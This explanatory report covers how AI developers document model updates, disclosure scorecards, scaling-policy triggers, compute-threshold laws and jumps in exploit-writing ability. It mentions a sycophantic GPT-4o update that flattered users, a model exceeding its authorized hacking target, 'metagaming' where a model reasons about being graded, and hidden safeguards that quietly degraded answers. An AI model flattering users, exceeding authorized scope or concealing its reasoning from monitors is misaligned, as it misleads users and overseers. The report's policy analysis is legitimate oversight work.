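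Anthropic estimates that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, but that is an average over all users, and most people never ask about viruses or software flaws. A toxicologist could run into the safeguards daily, and the launch scores would be a poor guide for that person. The Fable 5.2 scores on its product page come from runs with safeguards on, except where the page notes otherwise, so they include any interruptions the benchmark tasks caused.

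### The limits that Fable 5 users could not see

Users could see when the cybersecurity and biology safeguards were triggered. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, it also had safeguards against work on frontier AI development, but users got no notice when these were triggered. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately limited how useful the answer would be. These safeguards targeted requests about building pretraining pipelines, specialized AI chips, and systems that spread training across many computers.

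Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equivalent protections. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

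The passage was easy to miss in a 319-page document. It got much more attention the next day, when Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent, and called the hidden ones the damaging part.

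The critics were right that an engineer who got poor advice about a training system couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability, had made a chance error or was restricted. An outside researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development could have recorded a score well below the model's real ability. The 0.03% figure doesn't resolve this problem, because the affected requests came mostly from the small group of people who do this work. A rival who sees a block knows to rephrase the request, which is a reason for secrecy, but the same reason applies to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which Anthropic had made visible.

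Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff." From then on, flagged requests about AI development went to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards, and users could see when this happened. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

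The card's changelog for June 11 records the switch section by section. In the section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies, one edit removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the original safeguards, which were hidden and had deliberately undermined such research in a mild way.

Anthropic's public description of the limits on Fable 5.2 is less complete. The product page describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, names the older models that take over and explains how professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. It doesn't mention AI development. Anthropic had explained its limits on that work in the system card in June, so the omission isn't evidence that it has dropped them. But a customer who builds AI systems can't tell from the product page whether some of their requests will go to an older model.

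### How cards change after launch

OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month and listed the changes at the top.

| Date | Change to the Astra card |
|---|---|
| September 9 | Explained how the alignment tests relate to training and expanded the section on their limitations |
| September 9 | Renamed and rewrote a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart |
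| September 22 | Corrected Astra's scores on the HealthBench medical tests, which OpenAI had run with a wrong configuration |
| September 22 | Added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 22 | Added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests |
| September 29 | Added an appendix on "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra |

The first change affects a headline claim in the launch post, where OpenAI reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time on a difficult hacking task, while Astra never did. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had designed this test and tightened controls on its training and testing. A perfect score means less if the model trained on similar situations. Six days after launch, OpenAI clarified in the card which alignment tests it had built after training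 and how this one related to training. It also added that observing no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, a caveat the launch post doesn't include with the 0% result.

OpenAI looks for "metagaming," in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only doing the task. The rewritten section on grading emphasizes that OpenAI counts only the cases in which the model writes this reasoning down. This change in wording alone affects what a low count appears to prove, because a model could reason this way without writing it down.

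The wrong HealthBench figures had been public for 19 days. The changelog doesn't give the old or new values, so a reader would need a saved copy of the original card to see how large the error was. Anthropic's changelogs are sometimes more specific. When Anthropic corrected its rating of Fable 5's alignment risk, it printed both the old rating and the new one. In the same update, it admitted that it had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a design test, but had not yet made that change in the published runs.

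Journalists and customers mostly read these documents on launch day, so a correction three weeks later will reach few of them. A dated list of changes is still much better than an unannounced edit, because anyone who relied on the old figure can find out that it was wrong.

### Updates that keep the same name

A changelog for the card doesn't help if the model itself changes without an announcement. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was still called GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

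OpenAI explained on May 2 how the update had passed its review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle.

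OpenAI then changed its launch reviews. It would formally approve a model's behavior before each launch and treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to delay, even when the metrics were good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, develop tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

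By September 2026, OpenAI had kept part of that last promise. It publishes release notes for ChatGPT, and the Astra card's changelog is detailed. But the difference between the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol was still unexplained. OpenAI also warned in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it had originally tested. A name such as GPT-5.6 Sol can cover more than one version, and readers can't tell from the table which one produced a given score.

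Anthropic changed Fable 5 at least three times in its first two months without renaming it. On June 11, it made the AI-development safeguards visible. After suspending the model over the export-control directive, it restored access with new safeguards, which it described in a public timeline. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic changed the model to block about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic still restricted dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology.

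Anthropic announced all three changes. For a biologist, the August change could easily have mattered more than an upgrade to a new version. A researcher who tested the public product in June and again in late August could have found a large difference even though the version number was the same.

### How much do developers disclose?

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well companies document changes like these. It defines a silent update as one that materially affects users' experience but is not publicly disclosed. The update can be to the model's weights, to the surrounding system (for example, a new classifier or system prompt) or to the product, as when a chatbot and the programming interface run different versions.

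Their scorecard has 29 questions, which they applied to nine companies that sell access to their own models. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the programming interface, and the retirement of old models. They also cover whether outsiders can connect safety tests to the version on sale, reproduce results and monitor a model for changes. One person scored every company using more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents and ordinary access to the models. Archived web pages helped fill gaps from the previous year. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

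| Company | Points | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, but Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to them. Cohere therefore has the highest percentage and OpenAI the most points, but the gap is too small to matter. Meta's score partly reflects limited access, because its service had a waiting list for some of the study.

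The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offer model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Document a way to select an exact version that will not change | 5 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
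| Name the exact version that went through safety tests | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders verify that the version on sale is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
| Disclose the exact version behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most companies publish safety results, but customers can't confirm that the results apply to the model they're using. The companies' changelogs don't solve this problem, because they mostly record new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both figures) document changes in how existing models behave.

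Some of the confusion comes from aliases, names that a company can point at a new version whenever it likes. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. A business that wrote the name into its software in 2024 would have switched models repeatedly without changing its code. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of which version each alias refers to.

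Even a detailed system card can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main," while programmers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07." The card doesn't link those names to the dated versions. Anthropic is somewhat clearer. It uses fixed names for recent models and wrote that it ran the tests for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal snapshots.

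Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models for customers, on four questions. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate got three points each, and Fireworks AI got two. Hosts with similar scores still differ in practice. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so GPT-5 can behave differently on the two services. Together is the only one of the seven to disclose how precisely it stores a model's weights. Hosts can save money by rounding the weights more coarsely, which can affect the answers.

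The study measured disclosure and did not count silent updates, so a low score means outsiders can't check for changes, not that a company made any in secret. Other researchers have developed ways to detect silent changes directly, for instance by repeatedly sending a model the same prompts and testing whether the pattern of answers has shifted. These tests can reveal a change, but usually not whether the company altered the weights, the system prompt or a classifier.

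### A trigger for disclosure

Rules that require companies to report a "material" or "substantial" change rarely define it in terms of a model's behavior. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
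| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part around the model, such as a system prompt, classifier, routing rule or tool | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

The main advantage is that small changes require little work from developers. Anthropic's June change to Fable 5 would have required only a log entry. The August change would have needed one too, and its 85% drop in blocked requests might also have triggered a full evaluation if the fixed safety tests included enough biology.

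The drift trigger would have caught the GPT-4o update only if the fixed prompts had included the kind of emotional conversation in which the model flattered people. Even then, the company would only have had to document the change, not delay it. OpenAI has gone further by deciding that behavior problems can block a launch.

Abraham and Bucknall intend the proposal's thresholds only as illustrations. They also acknowledge that companies could tune their models to stay steady on the fixed prompts while changing elsewhere. Rotating the prompts or keeping some of them private would reduce this risk but not remove it.

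### Are there good reasons to say less?

Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a precise description of what a classifier detects would help people evade it. But a company can disclose that it changed a classifier, and when, without publishing the rules. Safeguards can also be visible to users without being weak. Fable 5 users were told when its cybersecurity filters had intervened, and Anthropic still judged those filters extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

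Developers keep their training methods secret partly because of competition, but that doesn't explain why a system card would omit the exact name of the tested version, since rivals would learn nothing useful from the name.

Companies also use contracts to limit outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that could restrict it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader bans on competing uses that might cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

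Yet the Astra launch post includes Claude scores that OpenAI measured itself, so these terms evidently don't stop large rivals from testing each other's models. They are more likely to deter an independent researcher who can't afford a legal dispute. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the company and have no commercial purpose.

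The time it would take is a good reason not to repeat every safety test after every edit. Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguards in two days, and a rule requiring a new 300-page card first would have kept the hidden safeguards in place for longer. That reason doesn't apply to a dated log entry, which takes minutes to write. Mistral already includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers, and Together publishes the weight precision it uses for each model.

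Proving that the tested model is the one on sale would cost more. Replicate comes closest, by keeping old versions available and labeling each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from the contents that changes if any of them change. An evaluator can record the hash and later ask for the same deployment, but customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the version the hash identifies. A similar system for ChatGPT or Claude would also have to cover the classifiers, system prompts and routing, which change more often than the weights. Keeping every old combination running would tie up expensive hardware.

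Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to resist because clear thresholds would make violations easier for auditors to find and would reduce companies' freedom to adjust a model quietly. Making disclosure less burdensome would not remove either objection.

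## Which new versions must be assessed for severe risks?

Most company policies require a developer to repeat its tests for severe risks when it judges a new model to be "significantly" or "materially" more capable than earlier ones, not every time it releases a new version. Under California law, the duty depends first on how much computation was used to train the model, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall below the threshold.

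Developers often do more than the rules require. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with every release. The triggers for assessment matter most when a release looks minor, because a developer in a hurry is then most likely to decide that its old tests are enough.

### Anthropic's old numerical triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic used numbers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, the company first ran a quick preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met that standard in either of two ways:

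- It improved on automated tests in risky fields by as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would predict.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last comprehensive assessment.

If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, although the executive in charge of it could still order a full assessment.

Effective compute accounts for both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the training methods. If a new pretrained model does as well on coding tests as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, it has four times the old model's effective compute. A developer could achieve this by using four times the computing power, or by using twice as much with methods that are twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining and called the method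 for measuring it an open research question.

The six-month rule covered improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, better prompts and better harnesses. Anthropic tracked these by elapsed time because it could not measure their effect. A point upgrade made entirely through post-training could therefore go without a comprehensive assessment until the six months ended.

The interval was originally three months. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its evaluations three days late. It doubled the interval to six months in October 2024, arguing that the shorter one pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

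Anthropic's example of a normal pace of progress gives a rough idea of how these rules would have applied to the releases of 2026. In the example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would apply first. Two comprehensive assessments a year would have satisfied the policy, while Anthropic launched at least nine models in nine months. In the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, effective compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.5. Even at twice the normal pace, or 81-fold a year, the factor would have been 2.3, still short of fourfold.

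These rates are illustrative, and the time between two launches only roughly indicates how much the models differ. But a single point upgrade would rarely have met the fourfold test. Under the policy, Anthropic accounted for this by comparing each model with the last one it had fully assessed, not with the previous release.

### What version 3 requires

Anthropic dropped both numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies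 finished.

This explanation is about the thresholds, but the same problem affects the fourfold rule. The preliminary assessment made sense when a quick test could show that a model was far from dangerous. Once models pass the quick tests, a developer learns little from them about whether it needs to run the slow ones.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, risk reports follow a separate schedule from model releases. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. The report also covers some models used only inside the company, including any that carry out large-scale research without supervision.

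Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. This analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those it has already analyzed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

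The internal trigger leaves out chemical and biological weapons. One likely reason is that Anthropic's main concern about these weapons has been large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which can't happen when only employees have access.

The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so Anthropic decides which upgrades qualify. Opus 5 probably didn't qualify, because Anthropic described it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale. Mythos 5.1 is harder to judge, because it scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal capability index and the policy gives no way to tell whether that is enough. Fable 5.2 seems the most likely of the three to qualify, because it scored 8 points above Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's public index.

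Small changes in wording affect which model serves as the baseline. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in April, the company compared a new model with those in its most recent risk report. Version 3.4 also allows comparison with models it has analyzed in a system card or another public document. The baseline can now rise with each card, so each upgrade in a series differs less from the model it is compared with.

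Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, after the August risk report, and the next report is due by February 2027. The model could therefore be on sale for about five months before a risk report has to cover it. Until then, readers depend on its system card.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research institute GovAI welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about the limits of its policy than make promises it won't keep.

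### How other developers decide

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave up their numerical triggers, and both replaced them with descriptions.

| Developer | Early numerical trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2× effective compute (2023) | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address (2025) |
| Anthropic | 4× effective compute or six months of post-training improvements (2024) | "Significantly more capable" than models already analyzed (2026) |
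| Google DeepMind | 6× effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |

Google DeepMind's wording is the broadest of the three. A model can qualify for assessment by gaining a new ability or improving at an old one, and the improvement doesn't have to bring it near a dangerous level. Under this wording, Fable 5.1's 28-point gain in scientific computing would probably count as material, but its 1-point gain on SWE-bench Pro probably wouldn't.

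The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a narrower test. An upgrade can be much better at ordinary work and still fall outside the framework if OpenAI doesn't think the gain could plausibly lead to a new threshold. The framework's examples of what it covers include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. A change in access can raise risk without any change to the weights.

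OpenAI has to measure an update before it can know whether the gain was "unexpectedly" large. Any trigger based on capability has this problem, so developers usually start with a quick round of tests. This works only if those tests can still distinguish one version from the next, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that they often can't.

Meta's February 2025 framework applies to its most advanced models, defined as those that match or exceed the most capable models in existence. A company that has fallen behind its rivals could therefore release a large upgrade that the framework doesn't cover. This limit has some logic, since a model weaker than others already on sale adds less to the overall risk. But the comparison leaves out differences in safeguards, and Meta has released the weights of many of its models, which lets users remove the safeguards.

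xAI put its numbers in a different place. Its framework of August 2025 sets pass marks for the tests. For example, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A pass mark is easy to check, but it helps only if the company runs the test again on each new version.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a framework in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by how close they come to defined dangers, and the controls tighten from green to red. The laboratory trains its own models, but it is a research institute rather than one of the companies whose models compete most directly with Claude and GPT.

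### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

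The law doesn't define "substantially modified," but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This allows for differences between companies, but it also lets each company set the rule for its own upgrades. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for companies of this size, although a public finding that a company broke the law could do it more damage.

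New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that bring it close to California's law, so the two laws will probably cover mostly the same models. A company that has decided what "substantially modified" means under California's law has good reason to use the same meaning in New York.

The European Union's rules deal with updates in more detail. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

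A company that follows the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed what the model can do. It must also review its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The European Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so if Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by training Fable 5 further, it would need to update its Fable 5 report rather than submit one for a new model. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026.

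The Code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed in full. Broadly, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the old one on relevant quick tests. The developer must also not know of any new way the model could cause severe harm, or of any difference in design or safeguards likely to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip some requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders.

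This comes closer to a rule for point upgrades than any of the company policies. It is also rightly based on scores relevant to severe risks, not the coding scores in a launch post. A version that only became cheaper could qualify easily, but one with better agentic coding might not if the same skills raised its scores on cyberattacks.

### Does a compute threshold catch the right models?

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lawmakers based the threshold on computation because developers can calculate it before running any safety tests, and because for years the models that used the most computation were generally the most capable.

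The link between training compute and capability has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

The threshold in SB 53 counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that followed. Kaplan's figure appears to use a similar count. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. So most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model, and SB 53 would not require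 a transparency report for them.

Kaplan didn't list the models. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows the largest ones to be above the threshold. He guessed that Mythos and Fable exceeded 10^26 operations and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 did not. If he's right, the law covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the cheaper ones that far more people may use. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer because of its larger models, and it published cards for the Opus models anyway.

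Because training operations are added up across versions, a minor upgrade can make a model subject to the law. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the law doesn't apply. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for a point upgrade, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The upgraded model is a frontier model and needs a transparency report, even if it is only slightly better than the previous version.

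If a rival finds training methods that are three times as efficient and builds an equally capable model from scratch, it would need only about 3.7 × 10^25 operations and would not have to file a report. Nesov's guesses lead to a similar result. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. A model of the same ability would now take 10^26 operations, and the law covers only models that took more than that.

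Effective compute, the measure in Anthropic's old policy, accounts for better methods, so it would be equal for the two models in the first example. But effective compute is hard to measure, while a developer can calculate the number of operations from its own records. Outsiders usually have neither figure. Before Kaplan's post, people checking whether SB 53 covered a particular Claude model had to rely on public estimates, which he says were typically too high.

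The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, so it covers more of these models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at five times the EU's threshold but only half of California's. If algorithms keep improving, however, developers will eventually be able to match today's most capable models with less than 10^25 operations, and by then the EU's threshold will also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous.

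Some commenters on LessWrong saw a larger problem for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring big computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computation than governments assume, developers could train one on a smaller, less visible cluster.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that each company adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He supported the search for shared measures but warned that loss has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

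Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But it does not reflect post-training, so two versions built on the same pretrained model have the same loss, even if the newer one is much better at coding. Loss could help decide when a new generation needs scrutiny, but it would miss many point upgrades.

### Disputes over coverage

These rules leave room for argument. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 concerned what counts as a release, which older model to compare a new one with, and how to interpret a company's own framework.

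Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it the company's most intelligent model, but didn't publish a model card until April 16. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the testing and transparency commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul.

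In its reply, Google addressed whether it had tested the model, but not whether outsiders could check the results. Labeling a model "experimental" doesn't reduce its risk if anyone can use it. The label would also be a weaker defense today under SB 53. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, and it would be hard to argue that a product offered to ordinary subscribers qualifies.

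OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it wasn't a frontier model. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was not more intelligent than o3, the company's strongest reasoning model at the time.

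Yet GPT-4.1 was a large improvement in coding over the model it followed, GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. It was not an advance over o3, which OpenAI chose as the baseline. That choice is reasonable if o3 had been through a full assessment and the two models have similar strengths and safeguards. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so customers had no published assessment of o3 to consult when GPT-4.1 launched. Anthropic's current wording could lead to a similar dispute, because it also allows a developer to compare a new model with its strongest assessed one.

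The third dispute was over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53, a law that requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law. It read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself acting harmfully, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

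OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

The complaint was therefore about what OpenAI had to do after assessing the model. Whether it had to assess the model was not at issue, since it had published a system card. The Midas Project's reading seems closer to the framework's plain words, while OpenAI's fits the purpose of the safeguards, because a model that can't work independently for long has less opportunity to do harm. A company has a clear advantage when it can explain its own ambiguous wording after a launch, and under SB 53 the attorney general would have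 to sue to test that explanation in court.

A similar complaint against Anthropic would have to begin with its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that covers the requirements of SB 53. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from the law. The triggers in the scaling policy are mainly voluntary commitments, and breaking one would not automatically break the law.

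### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. That directive was issued under a different legal power.

Export controls limit who may receive a technology, however thoroughly the developer has assessed it. By contrast, SB 53 relies on publication and penalties, and doesn't let California approve a model in advance or order it off the market. Customers lost access to Anthropic's model even though the company had published its assessment on launch day, as SB 53 requires for models above the compute threshold.

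## Do small coding gains bring larger gains in dangerous capabilities?

Small coding gains can bring larger gains in dangerous capabilities, and the evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Several models released in 2026 gained little or nothing on an established coding test but became much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Most biology scores changed by only a few points, and some fell. Developers therefore test for each kind of misuse directly when they upgrade a model.

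### Which misuse tests do developers repeat?

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated automated biology tests it had run on earlier models. They cover planning laboratory work with viruses, answering virology questions that include images, getting past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and predicting how changes to a biological sequence affect what it does. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplies unpublished data for the prediction tasks, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Dyno had given one of these tasks to 57 people with skills in machine learning and biology. Mythos 5.1's average score beat at least three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score for prediction.

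Automated tests can't show whether a real person would get useful help, so developers use expert red teaming and uplift trials. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. In one trial of Mythos 5, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found that the model helped significantly, although a comparison group of three is very small. In a biology trial, five teams of three people reported moderate to high help at most stages, but none produced a plan without critical gaps.

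Uplift trials take a lot of work, and Anthropic may skip them for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the trials would be unlikely to change its conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports separate results for red teaming and a tabletop planning exercise, but not for an uplift trial.

Refusals complicate all of these tests. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for red teaming and its automated virology tests, but even that snapshot occasionally refused. Anthropic suspects that the snapshot also showed somewhat worse scientific judgment than the final model. If so, the red teamers may have underestimated what the released weights can do. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

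OpenAI also corrects for refusals, counting them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Adjusting for refusals raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures from 48.4% to 63.5%.

Cyber tests are easier to automate because a program can check whether an attack worked, for example whether the model retrieved a hidden file. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. Cyber tests saturate, as coding tests do. Anthropic has retired one called CyberGym, and OpenAI has retired two it had used to decide whether a model reached its "High" level.

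### How much faster did exploits improve than coding?

An exploit is code or data that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner didn't intend. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a test of whether a model can write exploits. The model receives 50 categories of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all, to turn a crash into a working exploit. A partial success earns half a point.

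OSS-Fuzz, another Anthropic test, also requires the model to find the flaw and gives no hints about where to look. It has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80% | – | 81.2% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 52.4% | 98.0% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | – | 90.0% | 87.2% | – |
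| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | – | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, number of top scores | – | 13 | 4 | 17 |

The SWE-bench Pro scores in the Mythos columns are those of the matching Fable versions.

Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the coding score rose by about 11 percentage points and the exploit rate by about 80. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat because the coding test had less room for improvement. A fairer comparison uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds of solving a coding problem rose by a factor of 1.8, from 2.2 to 4, while the odds of producing a working exploit rose by a factor of 79, from about 0.1 to 7.6.

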